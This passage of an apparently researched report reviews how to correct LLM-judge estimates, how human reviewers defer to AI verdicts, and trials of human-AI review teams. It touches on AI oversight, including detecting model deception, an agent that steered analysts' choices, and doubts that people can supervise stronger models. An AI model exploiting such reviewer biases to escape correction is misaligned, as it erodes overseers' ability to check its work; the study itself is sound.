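Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. Their judge, GPT-5.4, compared criticisms in pairs. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 matches, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of 94 non-matches, a specificity of 96.8%. For pairs of criticisms from different human reviewers, it reported a match in 6% of cases. The corrected rate is:

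(0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.839 = 3.3%

The correction is large because true matches are rare. Among 1,000 such pairs, about 33 would be true matches, of which the judge finds 29. It also wrongly labels about 31 of the 967 non-matches as matches, which brings the total it labels as matches to 60.

The corrected figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7.7%. The specificity estimate is based on three mistakes among 94 pairs. With one mistake, the same calculation would give 5.7%, and with six it would give a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether recommended titles were in a catalogue, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labels. The correction also cannot recover any cases from a judge that reports none,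 like the one in *Catching One in Five*.

#### Choosing between the two corrections

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the plain prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for the correction. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned estimate and 0.35 to 0.44 wide with the plain one. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost uninformative for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

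Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the share of true cases differs between the labelled items and the items under review. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and found that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased while the prediction-powered estimate did not. For example, people had assembled the labelled set of criticism pairs so that 43% were matches, and the judge reported slightly too few matches on that set. The plain prediction-powered estimate would therefore have raised the observed match rate from 6% to 9.7%, when the rate should have gone down.

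This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of items. None of the labelled pairs contained two criticisms from people, so using them for human reviewers relies on this assumption without testing it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one set of labels can serve for several evaluated models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Judges that favour models resembling themselves don't meet this condition. The catalogue study checked for such favouritism and found none. Its judge came from the same company as one of the four recommending models, but the judge's average was about 4 points too low for all four.

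An organisation that can draw a fresh random sample should therefore use the tuned prediction-powered estimate. Rogan–Gladen suits an organisation that has to reuse old labels, or one whose true cases are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any unbiased correction of this kind can achieve. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the human labels become worth at most this many times their number:

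1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, and that rate is at least 50%, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 100 of the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead accepted all 1,000 answers, it would still agree with people 90% of the time but would provide no information.

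In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the judge reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of less than two, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below two for models as good as the judge. The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle reduce the labels needed to a quarter.

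Using AI judges does not always reduce the human work needed. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, the 10% of human votes used for the correction came to 41 to 49 for each pair of models. Those votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, slightly narrower than the best corrected interval, so using the judges (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2) apparently saved no human work.

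Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Rogan–Gladen correction. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven AI judges they tested gave a more precise result than having people label the same number of items directly from the set under review, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Their formula implies that, to be more precise than direct human labeling, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half the items are true cases, and 93% when a tenth are. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

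The limit applies to estimating an average, not to how many items a judge may decide alone, which depends on how much harm its errors would do. An organisation that processes a million items can still measure its judge with a few hundred labels, but a better judge will not reduce that number to a handful unless its error rate is far lower than that of the work it reviews.

### Wrong verdicts that remain after a correction

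Correcting an average does not change any individual verdict. In the example with 10,000 answers, the organisation learns that about 74% rather than 82% deserve approval, but not which of the approved answers should have failed. If the answers were exam scripts, any student the judge had wrongly failed would still fail.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so its average was only 4 points too low even though about 12% of its verdicts were wrong. That judge could be acceptable for estimating the overall rate, but anyone acting on each verdict would have to plan for three times as many errors as the bias suggests.

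When true matches are rare, most of the matches a model reports may be wrong even if the corrected rate is right. Among 1,000 pairs of human criticisms, GPT-5.4 would report 60 matches, of which about 31 would be false. People would have to review all 60 to find the false ones, and they would still miss the four true matches that GPT-5.4 had overlooked.

The audit can improve individual verdicts indirectly, by showing which kinds of item need a different reviewer. This requires enough human labels for each kind to measure the model's error rate on it.

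### Spreading the sample across groups

Suppose an organisation can collect 300 human labels for 10,000 items. The model judge errs on 2% of the 9,000 routine items and 30% of the 1,000 contested ones. Proportional sampling would assign 270 labels to the routine items and 30 to the contested ones. Neyman allocation makes each group's share of the labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p.

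| Group | Items | Error rate | Spread | Size × spread | Neyman labels | Proportional labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 2% | 0.14 | 1,260 | 220 | 270 |
| Contested | 1,000 | 30% | 0.458 | 458 | 80 | 30 |

The contested items get more labels because their outcomes are less predictable. Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of the estimated overall error rate from 1.13 to 0.99 points. Proportional sampling would need about 390 labels to reach the same standard error.

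The organisation must weight each group by its real size when it combines the results. People would find about 4 errors in the routine sample and 24 in the contested one, or 28 in 300. That is about 9%, but the true error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The organisation doesn't know the error rates in advance, so it has to estimate them from earlier audits or a small pilot. If a pilot happens to find no errors among routine items, the organisation would estimate their spread as zero and assign them no labels. Human reviewers would then never see a new error there, so every group needs a minimum number of labels. A minimum of 150 keeps the 95% chance of finding an error that affects 2% of the group.

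Neyman allocation is also designed only to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible. To decide whether people should take over the contested items, the organisation needs the judge's error rate on those items alone. With the earlier prices and a human error rate of 10%, a person is worth the fee when the judge errs on more than 22% of items. Eighty labels give an estimated error rate of 30% for the contested items, plus or minus 10 points, so the true rate could still be below 22%. About 126 labels would reduce the margin to 8 points, which would be enough to decide.

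The Rogan–Gladen correction has its own rule for allocating labels because it needs them for both good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues' formula assigns about twice as many labels to bad answers as to good ones when an accurate judge approves half of all answers and is four times as likely to approve a bad answer as to reject a good one. They suggest first estimating the two error rates from about ten labels of each kind.

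*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, proposes seven ways to choose which items people label when measuring an LLM judge's agreement with human scores. The best result was a 41% relative improvement in precision over random sampling. An audit meant to find unknown errors still needs to give every item some chance of selection, because a rule that skips certain items will also miss any errors in them.

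### Deciding whether a model may replace an annotator

Some organisations face a yes-or-no choice about whether a model may do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, settle it by comparing the model with each person in turn. Their test needs at least three annotators who label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
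2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

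Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer than one annotator on 10, further away on 15 and tied on 75. Counting ties for both, the model scores 85% and the annotator 90%. With a margin of 20 points, the model only has to exceed 70%, so it wins against this annotator despite being slightly worse. Because the margin can change the outcome, an organisation should set it before seeing the results.

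On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six models passed. That figure is generous because it counts the best combination of model and prompt on each data set. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) counted the results for every pairing of 18 models with 20 data sets. The models passed in 35% of pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of five prompting methods for each pairing.

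The newer test also works when different people label different items, as they did in 11 of those data sets. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the model passes if the replacement demonstrably increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, but the human labels must show at least fair agreement, since otherwise the model has no common standard to match.

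Both tests measure closeness to the other annotators, so a model that shares their bias will pass. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group where this matters. A pass also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because the newer test replaces only one label in a set that otherwise comes from people. Models' errors overlap more than people's do, so three model labels could all contain the same mistake.

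A model that passes its test still needs random audits, because the test can miss rare errors. A test set of 100 items has a 13% chance of containing no example of an error that affects 2% of items. Even if the set contained a few examples, they would hardly change the overall result.

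## How people err when they check a model's verdict

Routers, audits and corrections all rely on a person who can check the model's verdict. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend this kind of check, with clinicians reviewing and approving AI outputs before anyone uses them. But a reviewer has to see an output to approve it, and seeing it affects the reviewer's judgement.

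Such a reviewer can accept a wrong verdict or overturn a right one. If the model errs on a share m of items, and the reviewer corrects a share s of the wrong verdicts and overturns a share f of the right ones, the final error rate is:

m × (1 − s) + (1 − m) × f

In the earlier cost example, where the model erred on 25% of contested items, a human review was worth its fee only if it lowered the error rate by at least 12 percentage points. A reviewer who never overturns a right verdict must therefore correct at least 48% of the wrong ones, and the minimum rises to 78% if the reviewer overturns 10% of the right ones.

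### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. A reviewer who trusts the machine reads the item less closely and misses errors they would otherwise catch. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which correct advice made physicians more accurate, but occasional wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were unaided.

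Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, can affect reviewers even if they don't trust machines. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) gives the example of a meeting in which the first number anyone mentions pulls later estimates towards it. A teacher who would have given an essay 8 out of 10 may, after seeing a suggested mark of 5, adjust upwards from 5 and stop at 7.

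Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief and undervalue information that conflicts with it (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, *Confirmation Bias*). It affects how people look for evidence and how they weigh it. A reviewer who already believes the model's verdict will notice supporting facts and may never look for one that refutes it.

Each of these biases makes the human verdict partly a copy of the model's. Suppose a person and a model have the same error rate, and the person copies the model on a random half of the items and judges the rest independently. Their errors then correlate at 0.5, and the Kish formula gives 2 / (1 + 0.5) = 1.33 effective votes, so a full human review adds only a third of a vote to the model's one.

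### Physicians with a failing AI

In a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, as Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

When the AI was 90% reliable, it would have done better alone than the physicians did with its help, so the physicians must have overturned at least a tenth of its correct verdicts. In the last block, all the AI's verdicts were wrong, and the physicians gave the right answer in only 58% of cases. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which may have alerted some physicians and confused others.

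If a reviewer of the contested items in the cost example corrected 58% of wrong verdicts and overturned 10% of right ones, errors would fall from 25 to 18 per 100 items. The total cost would be $15.01 per item, compared with $12.51 for the model alone and $11 for a person who judged without the model. The two rates come from different blocks of a study on a single diagnostic skill, so the example only illustrates that a check can catch most errors and still cost more than it saves.

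Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were still in training, which may have made the fault harder for them to recognise. But most real failures are less abrupt than this one, and a gradual decline would probably be harder to notice. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report problems with a model may therefore learn of them late.

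### The same wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the effect of the AI label from the effect of the suggested verdict. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI had. The mark was always three points off, either too harsh (the correct mark was 8) or too lenient (the correct mark was 2). Teachers could easily work out the correct mark from an on-screen list showing which of the student's five answers were right.

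The table gives the average distance between the teachers' own marks and the correct mark.

| Suggested mark | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The label had no significant effect for lenient marks. The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, but in a combined analysis the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

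Teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to an equally harsh colleague. But their marks ended up slightly further from the correct one when the AI had been too lenient than when it had been too harsh.

The label saying who gave the suggested mark also matters less than the mark itself. Teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work still ended up 1.4 or 1.9 points off, although the information they needed was on the screen. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the difference may be ordinary disagreement about marking. Still, hiding that a mark came from an AI would probably remove only a small part of the error.

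Goulas and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that strictness makes an AI seem competent. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI below a colleague. The label effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. So choosing reviewers for their technical confidence may not produce better checks.

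### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

The teachers had only one exercise to look at and little reason to study it for long. Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They revised their estimate after seeing GPT-4's answer, and gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes.

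GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants were right on about 74%. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right.

Participants' written summaries help explain this. Many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer. But these were specialist questions, and a non-expert with 20 minutes could easily miss the contrary evidence. GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would make fewer errors, but those that remained would probably be harder for a non-expert to detect.

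Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, which seemed to show that people can oversee a model by questioning it. Participants who could talk to a model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone. But on factual questions, they did best when they asked the model nothing. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one.

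Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and copies a model with 75% accuracy on the others. This person scores 40 + 45 = 85%, more than the model, without detecting any of its errors on the questions they didn't know. As models improve, the share of questions on which the person knows better shrinks, and the advantage disappears.

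The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the questioning itself may have done no harm. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, which fits the explanation because they could not have known those answers in advance.

### Experts and judgement calls

The tasks in all these experiments had a correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial on decisions that have more than one reasonable answer. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to decide, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by production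 (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across four analytical decisions. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, whether to expand the programme or end it, was smaller and not statistically significant. But the four coin flips that determined which options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.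 The agent could therefore affect the conclusion through the earlier choices.

Following an agent's advice is not an error when both options are defensible, and many of the analysts may have had no opinion when the agent gave its own. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and the agent was instructed to take a side, so its influence may be weaker in ordinary work.

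Ordinary agents also favour particular options. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five in 91% of runs. If a hundred analysts in different organisations follow the same agent's default choices, their matching results will look like independent confirmation. Each analysis could pass a review for mistakes, because each choice is reasonable on its own.

Taking the agent away would be a poor solution. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A good check has to keep these gains on technical work while getting an independent opinion on the judgement calls.

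### Designing the human check

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that watchfulness alone is unreliable and that design has to support it. Warning reviewers has a poor record on its own. Recchia and colleagues told participants that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", but the participants still grew more confident in its wrong answers. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that warnings about biased AI do not make users better at avoiding its effects.

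Evidence is mixed on whether training or selecting reviewers reduces these errors. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on the Greek experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance, and work by Beck and others in which people sceptical of AI caught more errors. An organisation that selects sceptics should also check how many correct verdicts they overturn.

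#### A human verdict before the AI's

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's is a popular remedy for anchoring, often called cognitive forcing. Neely reports that it did not improve performance overall in the heart-sound study. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right in 52% of cases, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right in 65%. The study had only 48 physicians, so chance may account for some of this gap.

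The other experiments also suggest that an earlier opinion offers limited protection. Recchia and colleagues' participants all recorded an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and about 7% of the cases where it agreed. The 60% probably rests on only a couple of dozen decisions, since the agent's verdict usually came first. Analysts kept their view in the other 40%, though people who commit early may be more confident to begin with.

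Having physicians write down a guess before they see the AI's verdict may not stop them from deferring to it, because they still give their final verdict afterwards. Writing down a guess gives a physician who is unsure about a sound no new information, and the physician can abandon the guess as soon as the AI disagrees. A firm first opinion carries the opposite risk. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

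An organisation could avoid both problems by making the first human verdict final unless the AI disagrees, and sending disagreements to a second person who sees neither verdict. None of these trials tested this procedure, but the cost example gives a rough estimate of its value. If the model errs on 25% of yes-or-no items and each person on 10%, all independently, the first person and the model disagree on 30% of items. Taking the majority of the three verdicts on those items gives a final error rate of 5.5% and a total cost of $10.56 per item, slightly less than the $11 for one person alone. The benefit would be smaller if people and the model made some of the same errors.

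#### Hiding the AI's verdict

A reviewer who never sees the model's verdict cannot anchor on it. Hiding the verdict is essential for audit samples, because auditors who copy the judge's verdicts make the judge look better than it is. In the earlier example, auditors found a gap of 8 points, which lowered the estimated approval rate from 82% to 74%. If they had seen the judge's verdicts and copied a random half of them, the gap would have shrunk to 4 points and the corrected rate would have been 78%.

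Reviewers may guess a model's verdict even when it is hidden, so hiding it is not a complete safeguard. Recchia and colleagues warn that people who believe a model is highly competent may be biased by what they expect it to conclude. If a queue contains only escalated items, its reviewers also know that the model was unsure. Mixing in randomly chosen items would make the model's uncertainty harder to infer.

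The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the whole review without the model's help. Having the AI check their work afterwards would keep some of that help. Clinicians interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* liked the idea of an AI that looks for errors in human readings of medical scans. The person's first reading would then be independent, but the AI's comments would influence any later revision.

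#### Evidence instead of a conclusion

If a suggested verdict distorts judgement, a model could supply only the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. The trials give little reason to expect that adding explanations to a verdict would help much, although *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers beside the suggested mark and still gave marks far from the correct one.

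Recchia and colleagues tested a more active form of help. For each GPT-4 answer, half of their 106 participants received six questions, also written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group was right on 73% of items and the control group on 74%, which was not a significant difference. Poor guidance is one likely reason, since a model that can't identify the weak points in its own answer is poorly placed to direct a search for them. For the items GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

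An earlier experiment, with 192 participants and the older GPT-3.5, gave some participants arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but they did not make people more accurate than the model.

None of these tests withheld the conclusion, so we can learn little from them about the effect of showing evidence on its own. Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. They propose that agents either give the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. For judgement calls, giving the best case for each option at least lets the reviewer compare them. Where there is a right answer, the reviewer needs evidence they can check without the model, such as the original file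 or a test result.

#### Limits on volume

Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found that a heavy mental load makes automation bias worse. This suggests that reviewers should handle fewer items. Interviewees in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* describe how AI can add to the load. For example, a clinician who has to cross-check every area that a system highlights on a chest X-ray must sustain a high level of attention all day.

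But none of these experiments compared workloads, so they provide no basis for a specific limit. People missed errors even without a heavy workload. The teachers reviewed one exercise each, and Recchia and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes per question. A limit may keep fatigue from making reviewers worse, but it will not give them knowledge they lack or stop them from anchoring on the model's verdict. It also leaves more items to the model, so it makes sense only with a router that sends people the items they judge better than the model does.

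#### Planted errors

Neely proposes inserting known errors into the reviewers' work and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Such a test matters because reviewers' own impressions are unreliable, as shown by the physicians who did not notice that an AI was failing completely. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 160 planted errors.

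The test also needs correct verdicts, to measure how often reviewers overturn them, and errors in both directions. If all the planted marks were too harsh, for example, the test could not show that teachers also leave lenient marks too high. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as confident errors found in an earlier audit, because reviewers who catch absurd errors may still miss plausible ones. Someone must also remove the planted items before they affect a student or a patient.

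Planted errors do not work for judgement calls without a right answer, but an organisation could use the coin flip from the Anthropic trial instead. It would randomly vary which of two defensible options the model recommends and count how often reviewers choose the recommended one. If they do so about half the time, the recommendation has no detectable influence. The closer the figure gets to 100%, the less the human verdict adds. Both methods measure vigilance, but whether they also improve it has yet to be tested.

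#### Required reasons

A reviewer's ability to justify a decision may not show that they have thought about it, though organisations often require justifications on that assumption. When analysts in the Anthropic trial explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Their written reasons would have convinced a supervisor that they had exercised independent judgement, and perhaps some had, since a good argument can persuade people.

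A short note on the analyst's reasoning is probably more useful if it is written before consulting the AI. An analyst who has just read a fluent argument for one option can easily reuse it. The earlier note also gives the organisation something to compare with the final decision. KIberblick recommends such a note, together with a record of which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person examined.

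If reviewers have to write an explanation only when they override the model, accepting its verdict becomes the easier choice. Requiring an explanation either way would remove that incentive, but reviewers would then have to write one for every item.

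## Trials of people and AI reviewing together

People often review better with a model's help than without it, but paying for both is worthwhile only if they do better together than either would alone. If the model alone does better than the pair, the organisation could drop the person, save the fee and make fewer errors.

### The condition for a gain

Choosing between a person's answer and a model's can only help where exactly one of them is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formula for the most it can add:

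largest gain = the smaller of P(only the person is right) and P(only the model is right)

A perfect router would pick a correct answer whenever either reviewer had one. It would improve on the better reviewer only on items that the weaker reviewer alone gets right, and there are always fewer of these than items that the better reviewer alone gets right.

Shi and colleagues tested people and Anthropic's Sonnet on 3,957 items from eight data sets. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by a model and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. At least three online workers answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A perfect router, which would send each item to whichever reviewer would get it right, would therefore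 reach 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone.

The study also measured how often people and models err on the same items, which the earlier comparisons of human and model panels did not. On held-out items, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. By the Kish formula, the people and one model together give 1.42 effective votes, while the two models together give 1.25.

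A real router sends some items to the wrong reviewer. Suppose it sends people half of the items that only they get right, but also 30% of the items that only Sonnet gets right. It gains 0.5 × 12.7 = 6.35 points and loses 0.3 × 15.5 = 4.65, for a net gain of 1.7 points. If it sent people 41% of the items that only Sonnet gets right, the gain would disappear.

Shi and colleagues tested routers on 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better reviewer alone. One reason is that confidence only weakly predicted which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%.

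### What two meta-analyses found

A person who decides after seeing a model's answer also does the router's job of choosing when to rely on the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

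The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

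Combining the person's and the AI's judgments probably could have improved accuracy on the hotel reviews substantially. If their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, this is discouraging for anyone who wants people to supervise a stronger model, because people would be worst at judging when to trust the model where it most needs correcting.

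The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where people chose among fixed options. Most reviewing consists of decisions. Combinations gained 0.19 on creating content, although this could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to tell whether this helps.

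*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Systems in which people and AI handled different subtasks did better than others, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

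AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the newer analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from another model family checked a further sample. The researchers acknowledge that different families may make similar errors, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the results, which matches the conventional analysis of 2024.

### Showing a prediction or dividing the cases

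Radiology provides a direct comparison between giving a person AI assistance and assigning each case to either a person or an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied at random whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

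Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the two opinions. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

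final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The ideal weights are both 1 if "AI's evidence" includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

In an invented example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance of a disease that 10% of patients have. The AI responds to the same shadow and estimates 40%. If the AI's estimate were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of disease by six. Even at the low weight of 0.26, it raises the radiologist's estimate to 32%, though the AI may have seen nothing that the radiologist hadn't.

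Agarwal and colleagues then used the experiment's data to work out the best way to handle each case for one condition, airspace opacity. A case could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction, depending on the AI's score. A human reading cost $10. If a missed case cost less than $100, almost every case went to the AI alone. If it cost far more, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, usually without the prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this policy reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 per case.

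Nobody has tried this division on new cases. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a division of work on real patients. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Swedish screening. The trial assigned 105,934 women at random either to this procedure or to one supported by AI:

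1. A commercial AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.
3. The AI marked suspicious areas on the scans to help the radiologists.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. A hundred scans therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the reduction the trial measured.

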